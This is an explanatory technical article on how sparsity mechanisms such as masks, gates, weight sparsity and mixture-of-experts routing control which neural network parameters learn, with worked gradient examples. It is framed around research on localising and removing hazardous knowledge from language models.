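# How architectural sparsity decides which parameters receive learning signal

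## How a training example changes a network's parameters, and what can stop it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To set them, a training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. Large language models have billions of parameters, and in the simplest designs every example shifts nearly all of them.

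Architectural sparsity is a loose name for designs in which a given example uses, or changes, only part of the network. Some of these designs leave parts of the network out of the computation for some inputs, while others keep a part in the computation but block any change to it. Engineers mostly choose them to save computation or to protect something the network has already learned. These designs also restrict where knowledge can form, because an example can add knowledge only to the parameters it changes. Since about 2024, several research groups have tried to use this restriction for AI safety. For example, if knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus could form only in a known part of a model, the developer could delete that part before releasing the model.

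### From a prediction to an update

Most parameters are weights. A weight sits on the connection between two units (also called neurons) and multiplies the number that passes along it. In the forward pass, the network computes each unit's output, called its activation, layer by layer. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, usually adds a constant of its own, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer's activations are the prediction. A loss function then computes a single number from the prediction and the right answer, and this number grows as the prediction gets worse. A language model predicts a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability.

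To improve the prediction, training needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as two forward passes. Another way to find it is to change each weight slightly in turn and rerun the network, but with a million weights this takes a million and one forward passes, according to *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Backpropagation dates from the 1970s, but few people appreciated it until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in 1986.

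The backward pass is the chain rule of calculus, applied from the loss downwards. It computes an error for each unit, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with that unit's total input. The errors in the last layer follow directly from the loss. Further down, a unit's error is the sum of the errors of the units that it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and the whole sum multiplied by the slope of the unit's own nonlinear function. Once the errors are in place, every weight's gradient is a simple product:

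gradient of a weight = activation entering from below × error arriving from above

The gradient step then multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. In practice, the program averages the gradients over a batch of examples before each step, so even if the design blocks one example from affecting a weight, another example in the same batch can still change it.

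A weight's gradient is the product of the activation of the unit it leads out of and the error at the unit it leads into. If either factor is zero, the gradient is zero, no matter how wrong the prediction was or how active the surrounding units are. Most of the mechanisms that keep an example from changing a weight set one of these factors to zero. The others compute the gradient as usual and then discard it.

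A zero gradient guarantees that a weight stays the same only under plain gradient descent. The AdamW optimizer also carries over momentum from earlier steps and shrinks weights slightly at each step, so a weight can change on an example that gives it zero gradient. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) uses a separate optimizer for each separable part of the network, which makes it possible to skip the step for one part entirely.

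### The parts of a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in terms of a residual stream. Each token of the text has its own stream, a long list of numbers that runs from the bottom of the network to the top. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. A block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP then processes each token separately.

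Methods for confining knowledge to a known place mostly work on the MLP. Its up-projection matrix turns the numbers in the stream into a larger set of hidden activations, and its down-projection matrix turns those back into a vector of the stream's width. In the largest model trained for *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025), the stream is 1,024 numbers wide and each MLP has 4,096 hidden units. Each hidden unit has incoming weights in the up-projection and outgoing weights in the down-projection, and keeping a training example from changing the unit means preventing changes to both.

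Many recent models have a third matrix. As *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) writes it out, a gated MLP computes

h = act(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x), and then outputs W_down · h

where x comes from the stream, act is the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden activation is thus a product of two numbers, and zeroing either of them silences the unit.

In the backward pass, the additive stream also lets error bypass any layer and reach the layers beneath it. Silencing one unit removes only the path through that unit.

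### Two units and one example

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how the ways of blocking an update differ. It computes

y = v1·h1 + v2·h2, with h1 = w1·x and h2 = w2·x

The w's act as an up-projection and the v's as a down-projection. Omitting the nonlinear function shortens the arithmetic without affecting the argument. Let x = 2, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 1, v1 = 1 and v2 = 0.5. The target is 3 and the loss is ½(y − 3)².

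The forward pass gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 2, so y = 1 + 1 = 2. The loss is 0.5, and the error at the output is y − 3 = −1. The product rule then gives the gradients:

- v1: error −1 times activation 1, which is −1
- v2: error −1 times activation 2, which is −2
- w1: the error that reaches unit 1 is −1 times v1, or −1; times x, that makes −2
- w2: the error that reaches unit 2 is −1 times v2, or −0.5; times x, that makes −1

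All four are negative, so the step raises all four parameters. With a learning rate of 0.1 they become v1 = 1.1, v2 = 0.7, w1 = 0.7 and w2 = 1.1. The new prediction is 3.08, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.003.

Now suppose that a designer wants this example to leave unit 2 alone. A forward mask does it by multiplying h2 by zero while the network makes its prediction. The weight v2 gets no gradient because the activation entering it is zero, and w2 gets none because its only path to the loss runs through that same zero. But the prediction has changed as well. It is now 1 instead of 2, the error is −2 instead of −1, and unit 1's gradients double, to −2 for v1 and −4 for w1. (Hard routing, which sends an input to a few selected sub-networks and skips the others, starves the skipped ones in the same way.)

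A stop-gradient on h2 leaves its value unchanged but blocks the backward path at that point. The prediction is still 2 and the error is still −1. The error can't reach w2, so w2 receives no gradient. But v2 is above the cut, so it still receives its full gradient of −2, the product of the activation of 2 and the error of −1. Half of unit 2 therefore still learns from an example that the stop-gradient was meant to exclude. Shilov and colleagues raise this objection to methods that block gradients at the activations, since the down-projection weights still learn from data that the designer meant to keep out. In a deeper network, the cut would also withhold part of the signal from the layers below.

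The remaining option is a gradient mask on the parameters. The forward and backward passes run as usual, but the program sets the gradients for w2 and v2 to zero just before the update step. Neither weight changes, and unit 1's weights get the same update as they would without the mask.

| | Ordinary training | Forward mask on unit 2 | Stop-gradient on h2 | Gradient mask on w2 and v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
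| Prediction | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient of v1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient of w1 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient of v2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient of w2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward mask and the gradient mask have the same effect on unit 2 but very different effects on unit 1, and the difference grows with training. Suppose the program repeats this one example until the loss reaches zero. Under the forward mask, unit 1 has to produce the whole 3. Under the gradient mask, unit 2 still supplies its constant 1, so unit 1 grows only until it supplies the other 2. Each network now fits the example perfectly under the conditions in which it trained. If unit 2 is deleted from both, the forward-masked network still outputs 3, but the gradient-masked network's output drops to 2. However, restoring unit 2 to the forward-masked network raises its output to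 4, which overshoots the target.

Every gradient in the network contains the error, and the error depends on everything that took part in the prediction. Excluding a unit only from the update doesn't change the error, so the other units learn as usual, including to rely on the excluded unit. If the unit is also left out of the prediction, the error changes, and with it every other gradient, so that the rest of the network is trained to predict without it.

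Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found the same problem in language models. They let texts repeated many times in the training data update only a reserved set of MLP neurons, and let all other texts update only the remaining neurons. Deleting the reserved neurons afterwards raised the loss on held-out text, and the increase grew as training went on. They call this co-adaptation, meaning that neurons that never learned from the same texts had still come to rely on each other. Shilov and colleagues apply a gradient mask on examples of the unwanted topic. On examples confidently judged harmless, they apply a forward mask to the removable part, which trains the rest of the model to work without it.

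A unit can also be active but receive little gradient when nothing is masked. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, added new units to an image classifier partway through training. The new units were about as active as the old ones from the start but received only a fraction of the gradient, and the gap stayed wide as training continued. Adding units to very small networks did not cause this problem, so the effect is not universal. The two-unit network shows one way such a gap can arise. Lowering v2 from 0.5 to 0.05 leaves unit 2 twice as active as unit 1, but w2 then receives a twentieth of the gradient that w1 does, because almost no error passes back through such a small weight. Activity alone is therefore poor evidence of where a network is learning.

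### The vocabulary of removal

Research on removing knowledge from models distinguishes the forget set, the data whose knowledge the developer wants gone, from the retain set, the data on which the model should still perform well. In one experiment in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the forget set was every children's story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, which made up a fifth of the training data, and the retain set was all the other stories. Researchers usually score the result by loss, which should be high on the forget set and low on the retain set.

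Ablation means deleting part of a trained network or setting it to zero. It amounts to a forward mask applied permanently after training.

Data filtering leaves the forget set out of training altogether, which is why Cloud and colleagues call it a gold standard. But the material to filter is hard to identify. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology content, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and filtering with it discards over 8% of the training data. Filtering is also inflexible, as Roland and colleagues stress. A developer who wants one model for the public and another for vetted virologists has to train two, and the cost of training rises with each additional group of users.

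Unlearning takes a model already trained on all the data and changes it to remove chosen knowledge. A common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model a little further to corrupt its internal activations on texts about that knowledge (the forget set).

A relearning test fine-tunes the model on the removed topic to see how quickly the knowledge returns. It can distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge that is hard to reach, which can look the same on an ordinary evaluation. Shilov and colleagues tested models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. After RMU, the model needed 50 steps of fine-tuning to return to the biology loss of a model with nothing removed. A model trained without biology and its neighbouring subjects needed 350 steps to reach the same loss. Roland and colleagues instead fix the amount of fine-tuning data, at 512 sequences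 or about half a million tokens in their main experiments, and record the lowest loss reached. They note that this represents an attacker with limited resources, and that with enough data even a filtered model would recover part of the knowledge. No method can make relearning impossible, so the fair comparison is with a model that never trained on the topic.

### The claim in five premises

The proposal for removable knowledge is to use gradient masks during training to steer whatever the model learns from the forget set into a chosen part of the network, which the developer then ablates. The remainder should behave like a model trained on filtered data, but the developer needs only one training run and can keep the complete version for users with a legitimate need. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which hazardous knowledge collects in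 a few experts (parallel sub-networks within a layer) and the developer removes those experts before the public release.

For this to work, five things have to be true together.

1. Labelled data can be steered. When somebody has marked an example as belonging to the dangerous topic, training can make it change the chosen parameters and no others. The arithmetic of the gradient mask makes this the safest of the five: put the mask on w1 and v1 instead, and the example moves only unit 2.

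2. Unlabelled data follows. No labelling is complete, and a dangerous document that slips through gets no mask, so it can change any parameter in the model. The claim needs such documents to update mostly the region to which the labelled ones went, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Without it, steering would have no advantage over filtering when labels are missing.

3. The rest of the network does not come to depend on the removable part. The gradient-masked network that fell from 3 to 2 is the failure in miniature. A developer who finds that deleting the dangerous part also breaks the useful model will be tempted not to delete it.

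4. The knowledge can be separated at all. Cloud and colleagues observe that a good deal of what it takes to build a biological weapon is simply biology. If the harmful and the useful ability run on the same internal machinery, no choice of mask can remove one and spare the other completely.

5. The method works on realistic models. Shilov and colleagues trained models of at most 254 million parameters and call their results a proof of concept. Roland and colleagues reached 5 billion. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) went up to 32 billion, but with small added modules on top of a frozen model that had already finished its main training. Realism is also a matter of what researchers remove and how they measure it. Wikipedia's biology articles are a mild substitute for weapons knowledge, and a higher loss on them is only indirect evidence about what a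 determined person could still get the model to do.

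## Gates and weight masks: scaling the signal or switching it off

The masks on the two-unit network either blocked an update or let all of it through. Gates can also work by degrees. A gate is a number that multiplies the output of a unit or a module (a group of units that works as one):

y = g · h

Here h is the module's output, g is the gate, and y is what the rest of the network receives. If the error arriving at y is e, the chain rule gives

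error passed down to h = g · e

gradient of the gate = h · e

When a gate g multiplies a module's output h, the weights that produce h receive their usual learning signal multiplied by g, and the weights that compute g receive a signal multiplied by h. If g is zero for an example, the module's weights receive no signal from that example, and the same is true of the gate's weights if h is zero.

Suppose two parallel modules produce y = g1·h1 + g2·h2, and each consists of a single weight with an input of 1. Both weights start at 1, the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the target is 2 and the loss is ½(y − 2)². The prediction is 1 and the error is −1, so w1 has a gradient of −0.9 and w2 has a gradient of −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.09 and 1.01. The modules started out identical and received the same input, but the first weight moved nine times as far. If the gates stay fixed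 until the loss reaches zero, w1 ends near 2.10 and w2 near 1.12. The first module then contributes 81 times as much as the second to the change in the prediction, because the gate scales both the weight's update and the effect of that update on the prediction.

The gates are usually trained too. Suppose they come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, so that one gate can rise only if the other falls. On the first step the two modules' outputs are equal, so the scores get no gradient. On the second step module 1 outputs 1.09 and module 2 outputs 1.01. The prediction is still too low, so the gradient raises gate 1, which multiplies the larger output. w1 then gets a bigger share of the signal, h1 grows further, and the gap keeps widening until the error is gone. The first nonzero gradient on each score is small (about 0.007), and an example on which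 the prediction is too high has the opposite effect, so the gap doesn't necessarily keep growing.

Most language models are trained with Adam-type optimizers, which divide each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. A gate that sits at 0.1 on every example therefore hardly slows its module's learning. But this division doesn't remove differences between examples, so a module with a gate of 0.9 on chemistry and 0.1 on cooking still learns mostly chemistry.

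### Gates that the input sets

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. That makes it a gate worth 0 or 1:

max(0, z) = step(z) · z

where z is the unit's summed input and step(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. Each unit learns only from the examples on which it fires. On all others, neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights get any gradient, just as under a forward mask. The gate itself never gets a signal, since a step function is flat on both sides of its jump. It opens or closes only when z changes.

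*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron dead if it becomes and remains inactive during training, outputting zero on the whole training set. Its incoming weights then get no gradient that could revive it. The layers beneath may still revive it, because they keep learning through other units and can push its pre-activation z back above zero. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), inactive ReLU units are common at individual steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

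Stricter gates leave more units dead. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories and let only the most active neurons in each MLP layer fire. With 8 active neurons out of 8,192, 3.5% of the neurons were dead. With 8 out of 16,384 the figure was 22.9%, even though the training program regularly gave neurons that had almost stopped firing a fresh random start. The neurons in the narrower of these two models had become specialists. A language model described sampled neurons from the texts that activated them most, then used the descriptions to tell which other texts would activate them. It was right 86.6% of the time, against 60.5% for a model without the restriction that had the same loss. (Guessing would score 50%.)

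Most current language models use softer gates. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016) introduced the gated linear unit, the product used in the gated MLP described earlier, in which act(W_gate · x) is the gate on W_up · x. The original version used the sigmoid function σ as act, which maps any number to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A gate score of −3 gives about 0.05, so the weights in W_up still receive about a twentieth of the signal. An earlier design also applied a squashing function to W_up · x, which shrank the gradient a second time. The gated linear unit omits that function, and it trained faster and reached better results.

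*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) brought these units into the transformer's MLP and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. One variant, ReGLU, uses a ReLU, which brings back the hard cut. Another, SwiGLU, uses z·σ(z), which can exceed 1 and can dip slightly below zero. A score of −3 gives −0.14, and a score of −10 gives about −0.0005. A negative gate flips the sign of both the unit's contribution and its gradient, so the update still points towards a lower loss. The model families PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons for its success as poorly understood. In a SwiGLU model, almost every hidden unit gets some signal from almost every token, though the gates make it learn more from some texts than from others.

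### Why shared pathways learn fastest

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out what gating does over a whole training run in gated deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network. These networks have layers joined by weight matrices, no nonlinear functions, and gates that switch layers and connections on or off. For any one example, the open gates leave certain pathways from input to output, and the network only multiplies matrices along them. Because different examples open different pathways, the network can still solve problems that no linear network can.

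The theory assumes that the gates are fixed in advance for each example as part of the dataset, so the network does not learn them. It also assumes that training minimises squared error in infinitesimally small steps, starting from small weights. For the exact solution, the correlation matrices that summarise the data on each pathway must also be diagonalizable together, which roughly means that the same patterns matter on every pathway.

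The update to the weight matrix W on a given connection is then a sum over every pathway p that runs through it:

change in W ∝ Σ over p of (weights after W on p)ᵀ · error(p) · (weights before W on p)ᵀ

This is the product rule for a single weight, with matrices in place of numbers and one term per pathway. The gates enter only through error(p), which depends on correlations computed over the examples that open p. Each pathway therefore behaves like an ordinary linear network with its own dataset. Other things being equal, a matrix learns faster when its inputs and outputs correlate more strongly or when more pathways run through it.

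A gated network can be trained on M kinds of input and M kinds of output, with a task for each of the M² combinations. For each task, the gates open one input matrix, a middle matrix that all tasks share, and one output matrix. The middle matrix gets a gradient from every example, but each input matrix gets one only from examples of its own kind, which are 1/M of the total. When the weights start small, the middle matrix changes √M times as much as the outer ones. Simulations with seven kinds of input and output agreed with this.

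The same tasks also have a solution without sharing, in which each combination has its own middle matrix. If one network contains both arrangements, pathways that lead to the same output work on the same error, and the faster learners shrink it before the slower ones have learned much. With ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, the equations give a middle matrix shared by all 100 tasks a learning rate 100 times that of a dedicated one. They therefore predict that common structure forms in the parts that most tasks pass through, leaving the dedicated parts with whatever error remains. A module meant to hold one dangerous topic would be at a disadvantage, because the shared parts would tend to learn whatever the topic has in common with the rest of the data before the module did.

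The advantage depends on how much the tasks overlap. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on a subset of the combinations and found that once training covered about 40% of them, the networks reliably learned the shared solution and could also do combinations they had never seen. Experiments on real images with 1,600 and 10,000 tasks showed a similar threshold. With large initial weights, the networks fitted their training tasks just as well but formed no shared representation and failed on new combinations. The bias towards sharing therefore comes from training from small weights, and gating alone doesn't guarantee it.

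In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) connected the theory of fixed gates to ReLU networks, in which the gates change as the weights do. Every ReLU network has a gated linear equivalent, whose gates are set by recording which units fire on which examples. This equivalent is useful as an explanation only if a few firing patterns cover the whole dataset. They found such a case in a task where a network had to list an item's properties, some of which applied in only one of three contexts.

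The trained network had no units specific to one context, although a separate group of units for each context would also have solved the task. One group was always active, and three others were each active in two of the three contexts and corrected one another's errors. Jarvis and colleagues showed, partly by proof and partly by simulation, that this arrangement learns faster than any other available to a ReLU network with one hidden layer on this task. With four and five contexts, each group that depended on context was active in all contexts but one. This suggests that ordinary training is less likely to give a topic its own units without intervention.

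With a second hidden layer, the overall pattern held, but the theory fit less closely. The timing of learning varied over 100 runs, and the theory matched the typical run better than individual runs. The tasks were also small and artificial. For a transformer with attention, shifting gates and an Adam-type optimizer, the theory suggests the direction in which learning will be biased, but its 40% threshold and learning rates are not reliable.

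### Merging experts instead of choosing between them

Models with experts usually send each input to a few of them, and only those few learn from it. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, proposed a method called SMEAR that trains every expert on every input. The router gives each expert a share r, with the shares adding up to 1, and the layer runs a single merged expert whose parameters are the weighted average

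θ = r1·θ1 + r2·θ2 + … + rN·θN

The shares act as gates on parameters. An expert's gradient is the merged expert's gradient multiplied by that expert's share, so on each example the experts' gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. The experts diverge because they start from different random values and the router gives them different shares on different examples.

Muqeeth and colleagues tested SMEAR by adding experts to a pretrained language model and a pretrained image classifier. SMEAR scored higher than a hand-made assignment of datasets to experts, by 2.7 percentage points on a set of language tasks and 0.6 points on images. Some specialisation emerged. One of the language model's routers assigned most datasets their own expert, with similar tasks sharing one, while another sent most datasets to the same expert.

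SMEAR makes one routing choice for the whole text, which limits its flexibility. With eight experts and 128 tokens, averaging the parameters once per text adds about 3% to the layer's arithmetic, but averaging them for every token would take about as much computation as running all the experts. SMEAR also doesn't fully exclude experts from updates, so an expert with a 2% share on virology texts still receives 2% of every virology update. Since the inputs only pass through the merged expert, no expert has to work as a separate component that a developer could later remove cleanly.

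### Weights that a mask holds at zero

A weight mask acts on single connections and, unlike most gates, is the same for every example. It replaces a weight w by m·w, where m is 0 or 1. This also multiplies the gradient of w by m, so a weight with m = 0 never changes.

The loss may still be sensitive to the masked connection. Masking v2 in the two-unit network lowers the prediction to 1 and makes the error −2. Unit 2 still outputs 2, so without the multiplication by m, the gradient for v2 would be 2 × −2 = −4, twice the gradient of v1. This gradient measures how quickly the loss would start to fall if v2 could grow from zero.

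*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduces RigL, a training method based on this fact. RigL starts from a random sparse network. Every 100 steps or so, it removes the active connections with the smallest weights, computes gradients for the missing connections as well as the active ones, and activates the missing connections with the largest gradients. The new connections start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's output, but they begin learning at the next step. The comparison below gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, for a network that scores 76.8% with all its weights.

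| Training method | 80% of weights at zero | 90% of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Smaller network without a mask, similar parameter count | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 75.7% |

The fixed mask did worse than a smaller network. Evci and colleagues continued training from a solution found with a fixed mask. The network stayed stuck when they kept the same mask, but reached a lower loss when they switched to RigL. A fixed mask can thus keep a network in a poor solution that it could leave with a few new connections.

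### Weight-sparse language models

To make language models easier to interpret, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small, weight-sparse transformers on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). After each optimizer step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They started with all weights in use and kept fewer over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

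This differs from a fixed mask because the program computes gradients for all weights, including those at zero. At each step, a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its update makes it large enough to displace another weight. Even so, many neurons died, and the program kept at least four nonzero weights on each neuron to reduce the number that did.

To test whether the models had become simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks uses only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from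 double, and an attention head copies the answer forward. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) likewise found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have a readable function of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

At a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Enlarging the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the leading ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the method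 as computationally expensive, and as hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Removing a small circuit badly damaged the task it served, but deletion can also cut connections the task doesn't use. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Deleting those components would also remove the other 32, which may serve other purposes. Weight sparsity also doesn't let a developer choose which weights learn a topic, because every example can change any of the surviving weights.

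The circuits also may not accurately describe what the models do. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated the main results and found evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the full model's computation. The test shows that a circuit can do the task when everything outside it is held at its average, but the intact model may do it another way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness.

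## Hard routing: why unselected experts learn nothing

In hard routing, a router picks a few experts for each token, and the program runs only those. The weights of all the other experts get a gradient of exactly zero from that token, whereas soft merging gives every expert at least a small share of each update.

The idea of dividing a task among experts dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues used several networks, each for a different subset of the training cases. Running every network on every input takes a lot of computation when there are many networks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville therefore studied networks in which small gating units control which parts of the main network run on a given example (*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, 2013). In their test on images of handwritten digits, each of 2,000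 gates was open about 10% of the time.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) applied conditional computation to language models with up to 137 billion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts layer contained up to thousands of experts, and each word used only a handful. The Switch Transformer of 2021 used one expert per token.

In a current transformer, a mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of the MLP in a block. Each expert is an MLP of its own, and the router is usually a single matrix that turns the token's vector x into one score per expert. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores, converts the scores into gates, and outputs

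y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x), summed over the k selected experts

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its gate. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers with 128 experts each and runs four of them per token, according to Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*.

### The gradient of an expert

Let e be the error that arrives at y from above. If the router selected expert i, the chain rule gives

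gradient of expert i's weights = g_i · e · (change in E_i(x) per unit change in those weights)

If the router does not select expert i, y doesn't depend on that expert, so the gradient for its parameters is zero. Hard routing thus acts as a forward mask that changes from token to token.

An expert gets zero gradient from a token that the router doesn't send to it, but it still learns from the other tokens in the batch that it does receive. If the router selects k of N experts for each token and spreads the load evenly, each expert processes k/N of the tokens, which is one in 32 for GPT-OSS-120B.

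In practice, experts rarely receive equal numbers of tokens. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding et al., 2026) shows that an expert's expected gradient equals its probability of selection multiplied by its average gradient on the tokens it processes. An Adam-type optimizer can enlarge the updates to an expert that processes one token in 1,000, but the expert still learns from only a thousandth of the data.

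The attention layers and the router learn from every token, and so do the shared experts that some designs run on all inputs. Hard routing therefore prevents a virology text from training most experts, but the text still trains the rest of the network.

### The gradient of the router

A small change in the router's scores usually leaves the same experts selected, so the selection step has a slope of zero except where one expert overtakes another and the output jumps. The task loss (the ordinary prediction loss) can therefore train the router only through the gates, which vary smoothly with the scores.

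The dot product of the error and expert i's output, a_i = e · E_i(x), is the rate at which the loss changes as gate i grows, so it is negative when a larger contribution from expert i would reduce the loss. The effect of a_i on the router's update depends on how the layer computes the gates.

In one design, the gates come from a softmax over all the experts, and the layer then drops the unselected ones. If A is the sum of g_i · a_i over the selected experts, the gradients of the scores are

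selected expert j: g_j · (a_j − A)

unselected expert j: −g_j · A

An unselected expert's score still changes because all the gates share a denominator, but the gradient for that score doesn't include the expert's output. When the selected experts help, the scores of all unselected experts fall, even if one of them would have done better. *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) treats the missing outputs as an error in the router's gradient.

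Shazeer and colleagues instead apply the softmax to the selected scores only. Dividing the selected gates by their sum has the same effect. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) uses this second form to describe top-k routing, which it calls the most prevalent mechanism. The unselected scores get no gradient. The gradient for a selected expert's score is again g_j · (a_j − A), but the gates now add up to 1, so A is a weighted average. A selected score rises if its expert did better than the average of the selected group.

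With k = 1, the router in this second design can't learn from the task loss which expert to pick. The only selected expert always has a gate of 1, so A equals a_j and the router's gradient from that loss is zero. The Switch Transformer avoids this by taking the softmax over all experts and multiplying the selected expert's output by its gate, which is below 1. When Liu, Gao and Chen removed that multiplication from a Switch model in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023), training went significantly worse, and with six experts it also became less stable.

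*Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that some models apply a sigmoid to each score instead of a softmax, with or without rescaling. Without rescaling, a selected expert's score gets a learning signal even at k = 1, but an unselected expert's score gets none because the scores don't share a denominator.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose two experts have scores of 0.1 and 0, and the layer runs only the higher-scoring one. A softmax over both scores gives gates of 0.525 and 0.475. Expert 1 runs and helps, with a_1 = −1, so A is −0.525. The gradient is 0.525 × (−1 + 0.525) = −0.249 for score 1 and +0.249 for score 2. One step of size 1 raises score 1 to about 0.35 and lowers score 2 to about −0.25, although expert 2 never ran. The first gate rises to about 0.65.

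Suppose expert 2 would have helped twice as much, with a_2 = −2. If the program had run both experts to compute the router's gradient, the same step would have moved the router in the opposite direction.

| | Before the step | After, using only expert 1's output | After, using both outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Score 2 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gate 1 | 0.525 | 0.645 | 0.40 |
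| Gate 2 | 0.475 | 0.355 | 0.60 |

A second step like the first would raise gate 1 to about 0.74. Meanwhile, expert 1's weights improve on these tokens and expert 2's stay the same, so a random initial difference of 0.1 becomes a real difference in quality. If expert 1 had been harmful instead (a_1 = +1), the step would have put expert 2 ahead. The router can therefore drop a bad expert, but it tends to keep selecting an adequate one.

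### Collapse and how to prevent it

In a large model, this feedback can leave a few experts with most of the tokens. Shazeer and colleagues saw this in their own models and measured its effect using perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next word (lower is better). A model with 256 experts, four active per word, reached 39.8 without balancing and 35.6 with it. The unbalanced model was no better than one with only 32 experts, which scored 39.7, and its busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, or about 28% of all words.

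All these models added random noise to the scores before selection, a common technique that gives lower-scoring experts a chance to run. In the two-expert example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each score would select expert 2 about 47% of the time at first and 34% of the time after one step. The unbalanced model still collapsed despite the noise. The amount of noise was trainable, so training could reduce it.

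The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that grows as the load becomes less even. Shazeer and colleagues used two versions. One sums each expert's gate values over a batch and penalises variation among the totals. The other penalises variation in the expected number of examples per expert. Either loss alone lowered perplexity to about 35.6, and changing the losses' weight from 0.01 to 1 made almost no difference. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) lists such losses as a standard part of the layer.

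Balancing losses can reach experts that the task loss misses. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a layer with rescaled gates in which the task loss depends only on the selected experts' gates, while the balancing loss uses all experts' probabilities. An unselected expert's score therefore receives a signal only about how busy the expert is, not about how well it would have predicted the token. He et al. add that balancing losses compete with the task loss and can hinder fine-tuning on a specialised subject.

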